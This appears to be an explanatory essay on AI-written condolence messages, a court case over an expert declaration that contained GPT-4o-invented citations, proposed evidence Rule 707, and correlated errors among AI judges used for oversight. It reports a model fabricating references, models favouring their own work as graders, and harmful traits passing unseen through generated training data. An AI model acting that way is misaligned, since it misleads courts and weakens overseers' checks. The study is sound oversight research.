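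Other results look more like bias. Readers in Nakano and colleagues' study often explained their lower ratings by calling the style mechanical or unnatural, but they had rated the same text minutes earlier. In the grading experiment, students had less trust in a teacher who had used AI than in one who had used a human teaching assistant, as Glessmer (2025) notes in a blog post on the research. Both teachers had handed over the work, so effort can't explain the difference. The students may have thought that AI grades less accurately, but that would be a good reason only if it were true.

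Some of the penalty may reflect what people are used to. Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* reports that disclosing AI use made people seem less typical, less committed to their work and less authentic, and so less trustworthy. Being unusual is poor evidence of not caring, and that part of the penalty should fade as more people use models. The part based on effort should remain as long as using a model saves effort.

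A better test would follow real senders. Suppose 60% of people who write their own condolence letters visit within a month, compared with 40% of those who use a model. A bereaved person who learns that a friend used a model should then lower their expectation of a visit from 60% to 40%. Lowering it to 10% would be bias, and so would lowering it at all if both groups visited equally often. Experiments with invented friends and anonymous strangers can't provide these figures, so they can show that readers infer something about the sender, but not how strong that inference should be.

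### When readers don't know the source

People often prefer what AI writes when they don't know the source. In a comparison of replies to 195 medical questions posted online, health professionals preferred the chatbot's reply to the doctor's in 78.6% of their evaluations, according to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*. The chatbot's replies were much longer, which may have helped.

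*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* tested the effects of a reply's real author and its labelled author separately. Readers rated chatbot replies 3.25 for empathy on average, and doctors' replies 2.60. They also gave higher ratings to replies they thought a doctor had written. The highest-rated replies were written by a chatbot but labelled as a doctor's, so a clinic that cared only about ratings would have a reason to mislead its patients.

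People can rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones even when they know which is which. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between human and AI replies, always labeled truthfully. In the first three of their four studies, people chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic. The gap in ratings was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when students had written the human replies, but only 0.2 when raters had picked the human replies for their empathy or trained crisis responders had written them.

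Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had. ChatGPT doesn't have to sacrifice anything to reply, so they were probably judging effort from the length and detail of the text. Costly signalling would predict this mistake when a once reliable sign of effort becomes easy to produce. Readers keep treating polish as evidence of effort, even when they know an AI wrote the text.

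These ratings still show that a model's words can do some good on their own. A reply can help someone name what they feel or work out what to say to a grieving parent, and a person awake at three in the morning may have nobody else to ask. But the reply gives them no reason to expect that anyone will visit.

### Meaning every word

A message that a model wrote is still sincere if the words match what the sender feels. Someone writing in a second language to a bereaved colleague might try several sentences, ask a model for help, and find in its draft exactly what they had been trying to say. A reader who decides that this sender doesn't care would be wrong, though not necessarily unreasonable.

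People have long used other people's words to offer condolences. Nobody thinks the sender wrote the verse in a printed sympathy card, and few recipients mind, because they can see that the sender chose the card, signed it and posted it. Roberta's card was different because it seemed to be in her own words.

However, it is harder to be accurate with borrowed words. Roberta's card said "I'm with you with all my heart". A model can supply a line like that in seconds, and a writer may keep it because it sounds right, without asking whether it is true. A writer who wants to mean every word has to cut any exaggeration.

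The writer must also decide whether to mention the model. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduces trust, but that exposure by someone else reduces it more. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 30. A writer who cared only about reputation would disclose only if the chance of exposure was above two in three. Honest people, such as the Peabody staff who added the line about ChatGPT, would bear most of the penalty for disclosure.

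A caring writer can do better by including something that an indifferent person with the same model probably wouldn't offer, such as a memory of the person who died that the family might recognise, or a promise to bring dinner on Thursday. Keeping that promise takes effort even if a model wrote it. The Peabody office could have invited students to talk at a particular time and place. Even if ChatGPT had written the invitation, students could have found out whether anyone cared by turning up.

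## An expert declaration with invented citations

In 2024, an expert in a Minnesota court case signed a declaration under penalty of perjury that included references an AI model had invented. A witness who lies in such a declaration can go to prison.

The case, Kohls v. Ellison, was about a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) to injure a political candidate or influence an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson argued that the law violated their right to free speech, and asked a federal court to block it while the case went on. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defended the law with declarations (written testimony) from two professors, Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock, who directs a social media laboratory at Stanford.

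According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, both declarations gave background on AI and on the dangers of deepfakes to free speech and democracy, which took up 26 paragraphs of Hancock's. The plaintiffs alleged that some of his material was fabricated. When Ellison's office asked him, Hancock admitted that two articles he cited did not exist and that he had named the wrong authors for a third.

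### How the references got in

Hancock explained the mistake in a second declaration, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes. He had pasted his own bullet points into OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn them into paragraphs. In two places he had typed "[cite]" to remind himself to add a reference later. He thought the model had treated these notes as instructions. It added references of its own, and he copied the result into his document. He said he had meant to cite two real articles, one of them his own.

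Hancock usually checked the references in his academic articles with software, but he didn't do so for this declaration. Ellison asked for permission to file a corrected version. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) objected that Hancock's claim to have edited the declaration "extensively" was hard to believe, since he hadn't noticed that two of the cited articles didn't exist.

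### Why the judge excluded all of it

On 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that Hancock was qualified and that his mistake was innocent. She did not object to his using AI for research, and she acknowledged that his claims about deepfakes might be accurate. But she found that the fake citations had destroyed his credibility with the court, and she refused to consider any of his testimony, even in corrected form. She kept West's declaration, which covered mostly the same topics.

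This may seem harsh, because the invented articles appeared in only two paragraphs, and Hancock's explanation gives some reason to think the problem was limited to the places where he had typed "[cite]". A corrected declaration would also have contained the same words as one he had got right the first time.

Provinzino's main reason was that Hancock had signed under penalty of perjury. A judge can look up whether an article exists, but can't easily tell whether an expert has summarised a whole field fairly, so has to rely on the expert's care. She was especially troubled that he had been less careful with a sworn document than with his academic work. The invented citations made his signature poor evidence that he had checked the other 24 paragraphs.

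A fake reference also does more harm than a missing one. Readers use references to check a claim without having to trust the writer, so a fake reference makes a claim look checkable when it isn't. The other side then spends time and money looking for an article that doesn't exist.

Allowing a correction would also have weakened the incentive to check citations. If a party can replace any fake reference its opponents find, it loses little by leaving the checking to them, and it keeps the benefit of the fakes they miss.

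The ruling seems easier to defend as a warning to future witnesses than as a judgement about deepfakes, because the court gave up whatever was true and useful in the rest of the declaration. That loss made little difference in this case. The court still had West's evidence, and it refused to block the law anyway because the only plaintiff entitled to sue had not shown the necessary harm, according to Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert Over AI Fabrications, Denies Injunction Of Deepfake Law* (2025).

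Provinzino added that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified what it produced. Ellison's office said it had not known about the fake citations.

### What courts ask of a witness

Hancock vouched for his declaration, much as Shlegeris did for his essay, but courts don't rely on a person's word alone. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) lists four ways a human witness can mislead a jury: the witness may lie, speak ambiguously, misremember the event or have misperceived it. An expert may also have poor grounds for an opinion, or none. The main safeguards address different risks, and most have a rough counterpart for machines.

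| Safeguard | Main risks it addresses in a person | Possible counterpart for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Oath and penalties | Lying, carelessness | Inspecting the software for deliberate false reports; penalties for its makers |
| Qualifications | Error from lack of skill | Error rates on cases with known answers |
| First-hand knowledge | Missing grounds | Records of what the machine measured, and where |
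| Disclosure of an expert's reasons | Missing grounds | Access to the data, settings and code |
| Cross-examination | All of these, and especially ambiguity | Trying other inputs; repeated runs; questioning the people who built or used it |

Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so the penalty for it did not apply to Hancock's mistake. The threat of that penalty is still supposed to make people more careful. Neither the threat nor his qualifications prevented the error, which was discovered because his opponents had a reason to check his references.

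Cross-examination is particularly good at exposing ambiguity. Roth imagines an eyewitness who tells the police he is "damn sure" that he has picked out the robber. If a lawyer could question him, he might explain that he means about 80% sure. If a police officer repeats his words in court, the jury may take them to mean 99%. The risk of such misunderstandings is one reason for the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them as proof of what they assert.

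In American criminal trials, the right to question witnesses is also constitutional. In Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from laboratory analysts to prove that a substance was cocaine. The analysts did not testify. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they were witnesses and that the defendant had a right to question them. The certificates gave the result but not which tests the analysts had run or whether interpreting the results took judgement. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that questioning can expose an incompetent analyst as well as a dishonest one.

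The four dissenters thought the way to find an error in a scientific test was to run a new one. Scalia accepted that there might be better ways to check a result, but answered that the Constitution guarantees confrontation. The dissenters had a point about accuracy, because an analyst who mixed up two samples without noticing will sincerely defend the wrong result. But a new test won't reveal that an analyst invented results in other cases, and it can't be run if the laboratory has used up the sample.

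### Questioning a machine

Roth rejects the idea that a machine's programmer is the real witness because the machine can't take an oath. She cites a case in which a laboratory instrument had analysed a blood sample for drugs. The technicians could not say independently what was in the blood because they had only the instrument's data. A programmer knows even less about a particular sample, but may be the only person who can explain how the program handles it.

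According to Roth, machines have their own versions of the human failings. Some are designed to give false information. Volkswagen engineers, for example, wrote software that made diesel cars report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. The threat of prison can't deter software, but investigators can read the code or measure the emissions another way.

A machine's output can also be ambiguous. If a diagnostic program reports that someone "most likely" died of a heart condition, a jury can't tell whether this means 55% or 95%. A tester can find out by collecting many cases in which the program gave that answer and counting how often it was right. An accurate thermometer can still mislead the jury if it stood in front of an air-conditioning duct and a lawyer presents its reading as the temperature of the room. Testing the thermometer won't reveal where it stood, so the court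 has to ask whoever put it there.

Software can also contain plain mistakes. An expert who examined the code of a breath-alcohol tester used in New Jersey found 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect the reading. He couldn't say with reasonable certainty that they had produced a false reading. The state's highest court let the device stay in use but required changes to the program.

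Testing can reveal some errors even without the code. The company behind TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, gives defendants limited access to it. Roth compares trying different inputs to asking a human expert hypothetical questions. Welton (2024) likewise argues that defendants can confront machines in practice, although some judges have called it impossible.

Repeating a run helps only against random errors. A program that goes wrong at random in one run out of ten has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong three times in a row. But if its code mishandles one sample in ten, all three runs on such a sample will be wrong, so the chance of three wrong results is still one in ten.

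Anyone could test GPT-4o on Hancock's task by giving it many bullet points that contain "[cite]" and counting the invented references. Lawyers could use the result to judge how much checking GPT-4o's drafts need, but not whether a particular article exists, which they can find out faster by looking for it.

### Proposed Rule 707

American courts already screen expert witnesses under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule clearly covers an expert who uses AI to reach an opinion. Its application is less clear when a technician presents the output of a facial recognition program but knows only how to run it. The committee that drafts the evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap.

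The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a human witness. It exempted "simple scientific instruments". A judge could admit the evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702, which a later draft spells out:

- The evidence will help the judge or jury decide the facts.
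- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, counts 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

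Supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which argued that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that such output often works like expert testimony, so nobody should be able to use a machine to avoid the tests a human expert has to pass.

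Some opponents thought the rule unnecessary. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called it redundant because existing rules can already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. The Justice Department told the committee that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that it would prefer no rule. Another opponent, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), warned that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence and that "machine-generated" also covered technology that isn't AI.

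Roth, who advised the committee, responded to the worry that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, she wrote that "the status quo already allows this". For example, police use Cellebrite software to copy the contents of phones. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Roth and a federal public defender distinguished copying a phone's messages from using software to identify its owner's key contacts. Roth said that under the current rules, a judge could admit the software's conclusion through an ordinary witness without testing it under Rule 702. The gap therefore exists even if few lawyers have used it so far, although judges can close it in individual cases by demanding an expert.

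The committee revised the draft in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires parties to notify their opponents in advance. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft does not apply to facts so well established that judges accept them without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

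The committee then decided not to publish the new draft and to consult experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect, if it ever did. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needed the rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project, and Rule 707 was still a draft in late 2026.

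The symposium also covered a draft rule on deepfakes. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Under the draft, a party making this claim would first have to produce some evidence for it. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. Sworn testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video would not usually be enough, because a good fake can fool an honest witness.

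### When an instrument deserves more trust than a witness

An oath can't improve a witness's eyesight or sense of direction. If a device has a low error rate on the same kind of task, it is reasonable to trust its output over the testimony of a sworn witness who disagrees.

Roth describes a man arrested in 2003 in a remote area near the Mexican border and charged with illegally re-entering the United States. The man said he was in Mexico when he was arrested. The officers testified that they knew the area and believed they were north of the border. One of them had also taken a GPS reading and typed the coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker on the American side.

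Suppose experienced officers are wrong about which side of the border they were on in one of every 20 such arrests, and GPS is wrong in one of every 1,000. The GPS reading is much better evidence than the officers' word. But if officers also mistype the coordinates badly enough to matter one time in 20, the marker is wrong about as often as the officers are. The court has to know how the officer entered the coordinates to judge the marker, and it can ask the officer.

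An error rate can also come from easier cases than the one in court. Roth notes that developers often validate DNA software under ideal conditions, although laboratories need it most for damaged or complicated samples that human analysts find difficult. Suppose a program is wrong on 1% of clean samples and 20% of damaged ones, and that 95% of the samples in a validation study are clean. The error rate in the study will be about 2% (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20). If the police use the program only on damaged samples, its error rate will be about ten times as high.

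In a New York murder case, two programs gave conflicting results for the same DNA. TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match with the defendant, Oral Nicholas Hillary. STRmix calculated that he was 300,000 times likelier than a random person to be a source of some of the DNA. The judge accepted that STRmix was generally reliable but excluded its result because the laboratory that produced the data had not done the validation studies the state required. A court later acquitted Hillary.

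A figure as large as 300,000 is hard to validate. If it is correct, at most one in 300,000 people who had not contributed to the sample should score so high. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 such people and none of them does. The true rate of false matches could still be as high as about one in 330, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 tests. A rate of one in 330 is about 900 times the maximum that the program's figure implies.

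Validation is itself a claim that people make. Somebody chose the test samples, decided what counted as an error and reported the results, perhaps leaving out some failures. Somebody also has to confirm that the laboratory used the same version of the program and maintained the equipment. Volkswagen's engineers designed its cars to produce good figures in official tests, so the results were no evidence of how clean the cars were on the road.

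For these reasons, the committee's note to the revised rule suggests that judges consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system and whether the other side can access it. Independent tests reduce the need to trust the developer, but the testers still have to explain what they did, though they needn't appear at every trial if the method is well established and nobody disputes how the laboratory applied it.

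The person who answers for the validation has to understand it. At a hearing in Hillary's case, the creator of STRmix explained why he treated likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as "inconclusive". A different cut-off could make the same DNA count for or against a defendant. Roth thinks programmers shouldn't make that choice alone, but the defence could at least ask STRmix's creator about it. A technician who had only run the software could have honestly sworn to the printout without knowing that anyone had chosen a cut-off.

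## Panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI developers want independent checks on their models, but human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have one model check another. These "AI judges" mark test answers, select training data and watch for bad behaviour in models already in use. Any single judge has its quirks, so some developers use the majority vote of a panel of models from different companies.

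When nine AI judges approve a wrong answer, they may all have learned the same misconception from the same websites. Their verdicts would look the same if the answer were right, so readers need to know how the judges came to agree to tell how much more evidence nine verdicts provide than one.

### When a second opinion adds support

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how much a novice should care about the number of experts on each side of a question. He imagines a guru whose followers adopt all of the guru's beliefs, so each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. But a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more when a follower repeats it.

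Suppose X has said that a claim is true, and Y then agrees. On Goldman's condition, Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y agrees | X said so, and the claim is true) > P(Y agrees | X said so, and the claim is false)

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio that Y contributes on top of X's. A blind follower agrees with probability 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement shouldn't change the novice's belief. Someone who repeats only 40% of what X says, whether or not it is true, also contributes a ratio of 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

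The gossip in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* fails this condition. David heard bad things about Alice from Carol and Bob, who had both relied on Eve. Suppose they both say that Alice cheats at cards. Eve says this with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and Carol and Bob each pass on 80% of what Eve tells them. Carol's accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.48 to 0.16) and should move David from even odds to 75%. If David knows that Carol got the story from Eve, he knows that Eve told it, so Bob will repeat it with probability 0.8 whether or not Alice cheats. Bob's accusation should therefore leave David at 75%. If David mistakes Bob for an independent witness, he will multiply the two likelihood ratios to get 9 and be 90% sure.

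Bob's word would give David more evidence if Bob could have come to a different conclusion. Goldman describes two ways this might happen. Bob might have evidence of his own, for example from playing cards with Alice, or he might start from Eve's story but look for reasons to doubt it. If he repeats 80% of her true stories and only 20% of her false ones, his word has a likelihood ratio of 4, and David should be about 92% sure. A second source can therefore be useful even if it depends partly on the first.

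The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we could count experts unless we had reason to think their opinions were connected. Goldman answered that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group, even if they never influence each other. His answer seems to apply at least as strongly to language models, which learn from much of the same text.

### How often two judges accept the same false claim

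*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls it "false agreement" when two judges accept the same false claim. A second judge is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, but when both accept the claim, there is no disagreement to alert anyone to the error.

The rate of false agreement depends on how often each judge is wrong and how much their errors overlap. Consider only claims that are false. Let *p*₁ be the share that the first judge accepts and *p*₂ the share that the second accepts. If their errors were independent, they would both accept a share *p*₁*p*₂. If their errors tend to fall on the same claims, we have to add the covariance, which is the correlation between their errors, ρ, multiplied by the standard deviation of each. The standard deviation of an error that occurs with probability *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

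false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 3.7% (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09). The table also shows the probability that a claim is true when both judges accept it. This assumes that half of all claims are true, that each judge wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, and that these wrong rejections are as correlated as the wrong acceptances.

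| Correlation between errors | False claims that both judges accept | Chance that a claim both accept is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 95.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

One judge's approval makes a claim 90% likely to be true, and approval from a second judge who makes exactly the same errors leaves that probability unchanged. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, Goldman's condition still holds, because the second judge accepts 93% of the true claims that the first accepted and 37% of the false ones. But someone who assumed the judges were independent would expect 1.2% of the claims both judges accept to be false, when 4.2% are.

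Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge, by asking judges about both a claim and its opposite. For example, 61 can't be both larger and smaller than 72, so two judges who accept both statements must have made the same mistake. The check misses cases where both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

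These missed cases can be common. Across three sets of claims, typically 8% to 37% of the jointly accepted claims were false, depending on the set. The check alone could establish only lower bounds of 2% to 11%.

### Models often give the same wrong answer

Language models often make the same mistakes, though developers who use several often assume that models from different companies make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested over 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

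Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people would tend to choose it too. But errors were also more similar among models from the same company, and among more accurate models even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A panel that included both would have counted nearly the same mistakes twice.

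Shared errors distort the scores that judges give. Suppose a judge has no answer key and marks a model's answers by comparing them with its own. Out of 100 questions, the judge gets 80 right and the model gets 60 right. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. If they gave the same wrong answer to 5 of those 15, the judge would approve 60 answers (55 + 5), which happens to be the model's true score. With 9 shared wrong answers, it would approve 64.

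Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation when they used real models as judges. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the right answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when AI judges marked free-text answers. They had nine judges mark answers from 39 models, and used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama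 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

Excluding a model from judging itself therefore doesn't remove the bias. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel's size can be very misleading if its members share errors. A more informative figure is the effective number of judges, meaning how many fully independent judges would be as reliable on average. Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate, and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times the variance for a single judge. For *m* independent judges, it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

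effective number of judges = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.44 between judges, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, because 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) is 1.99. Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors were in a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models picked the better of two replies in 1,000 comparisons with known answers. The panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, but its best member was right 95.5%.

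Kohli's main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was correct on 72% of items, while Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

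Ambiguity in some of these sentences, which meant a judge could be marked wrong for preferring a reasonable minority reading, can explain at most part of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of judges slightly, to 1.9. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

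A panel can outperform each of its judges even when they tend to make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and instructions as judges. Together they counted as only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than every individual judge. Whether a panel beats its best member probably depends on how evenly matched the members are. If they are about equally good, 2.6 votes should be better than one. In another of Kohli's tests, however, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%, because the other judges often outvoted the best one when it was right.

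### Judges from different companies

An obvious remedy is to choose judges from different model families (groups of related models, usually from one company). Three of the studies compared error correlations within and between families.

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |
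| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |

In every comparison, judges from different families shared fewer errors than judges from the same family, but the correlation between their errors was still well above zero. On Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the closest at 0.60.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether the lower correlation led to less false agreement. They used 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and true and false claims from five datasets. This gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. For these comparisons they used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The two methods in the table are different ways to build a probe.

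Pairing models from different families made little difference to false agreement. The rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them with the first kind of probe, and 8.4% within and 8.9% between with the second. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

Two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, which put mixed pairs at a disadvantage. When Gorbett and colleagues left those families out, the second probe gave 8.4% for both kinds of pair, and the first still showed a gain of about one percentage point.

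The formula for false agreement explains why the gain is so small. Suppose two judges from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate judge from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. But if the new judge accepts 25% of false claims, the figure is 9.5%. If the replacement instead comes from the original family but accepts only 10% of false claims, the figure falls to 6.3%, even with a correlation of 0.36.

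The models in these tests judged fixed statements without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason at length about another model's work. They do show that choosing judges from different companies is a poor substitute for measuring how often the judges are wrong on the same cases.

A different kind of check may help more than a different company's model. Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in each of five short programs and had four AI reviewers look for each bug five times. Each bug broke a specialised rule that the reviewers weren't given. Under one rule, the code for an injury's external cause can't be the main diagnosis in a medical record. All four reviewers missed that bug every time, but an automatic test based on the rule caught it. Three reviewers also missed a bug involving aircraft fuel reserves every time, while Google's model found it every time, so a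 different company's model does sometimes help.

The experiment was tiny, two of the four reviewers ran on Anthropic models, and whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were, so it gives little idea of how often such failures happen. It is still a good example of Goldman's first route to useful agreement. The test relied on the published rule rather than on what a model had learned, so its result could differ from the models' results when they were all wrong.

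### Judges related to the model they judge

A model is an especially poor judge of its own work. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which models acting as judges favoured text they had written. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch holds the models to the same standard as its human workers. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard. If the models had graded themselves, a bias towards their own work could have hidden the shortfall.

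Researchers call this tendency self-preference, and a repeated mistake alone can produce it. If a model writes a weak report because it misjudges what a good report needs, it will probably make the same mistake when it grades the report. Its approval then fails Goldman's condition, or comes close, because the model would approve the report whether or not the report was good.

Related models can also come to share traits that nobody can see in their training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the original model without the preference, on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

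A teacher that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that it depends on how the models are built rather than on a hidden message that any reader could decode.

This matters for judges because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Suppose a company trains a judge on data from a model closely related to the one the judge will later assess. The judge might pick up that model's tendencies, including a tolerance for its faults, and someone who read every line of the data might find nothing wrong. Cloud and colleagues didn't show that this has happened to any judge in use, but their result means that inspecting the training data isn't enough to rule it out, and that it helps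 to know which model produced the data.

### People share mistakes too

Human judges aren't independent of each other either. They learn from the same textbooks, read the same news and often train in the same institutions. If we discount a panel of models because its members share errors, we should do the same for a panel of people.

Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on three sentence-judging tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This suggests that people share errors too, but fewer of them. However, Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing at random from the answers 100 people had given for each item. A real panel of colleagues with the same training could be less diverse. The answer key came from the same 100 people, so if most of them misread a sentence, their misreading became the correct answer and couldn't be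 counted as a shared error.

Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites earlier research, on other questions, that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors.

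The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how many mistakes the models shared. If two forecasters know that a coin is fair, both give heads a probability of 50%, so they miss by the same amount in the same direction on every toss. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the correlation in Spiro's study must likewise come from events that nobody could have predicted.

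Spiro also found signs that the models had learned some of their errors from people. Before ChatGPT came out, Metaculus users overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by an average of 25 percentage points, and the models later did the same. The pattern was similar across the five subjects Spiro compared, though five is too few to rule out coincidence. If models do inherit human biases, a person checking a model's work is less independent than they seem, because they may find the same wrong answer plausible.

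People would lose still more independence if they asked a model for help. To look for this effect, Spiro checked whether Metaculus forecasts had moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's release. They had, but no more than one would expect if forecasters were becoming more accurate. The study was too small to detect a modest effect, and experienced forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

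Choosing a human judge therefore doesn't guarantee independence. But the Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than any of the three models, which is a separate reason to consult it. Its average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

### Accuracy or independence

A more accurate judge is often better than a more independent one. Gorbett and colleagues compared their probes with the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers, after adjusting for how often each method gave a yes. False agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the first kind of probe. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors, so the improvement came almost entirely from accuracy.

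Accuracy also limits how often judges make the same mistake, a guarantee that variety in a panel can't provide. The share of false claims that two judges both accept can't exceed the share that the better judge accepts alone. If each judge accepts 2% of false claims, both accept at most 2%, even if their errors are identical. If each accepts 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%.

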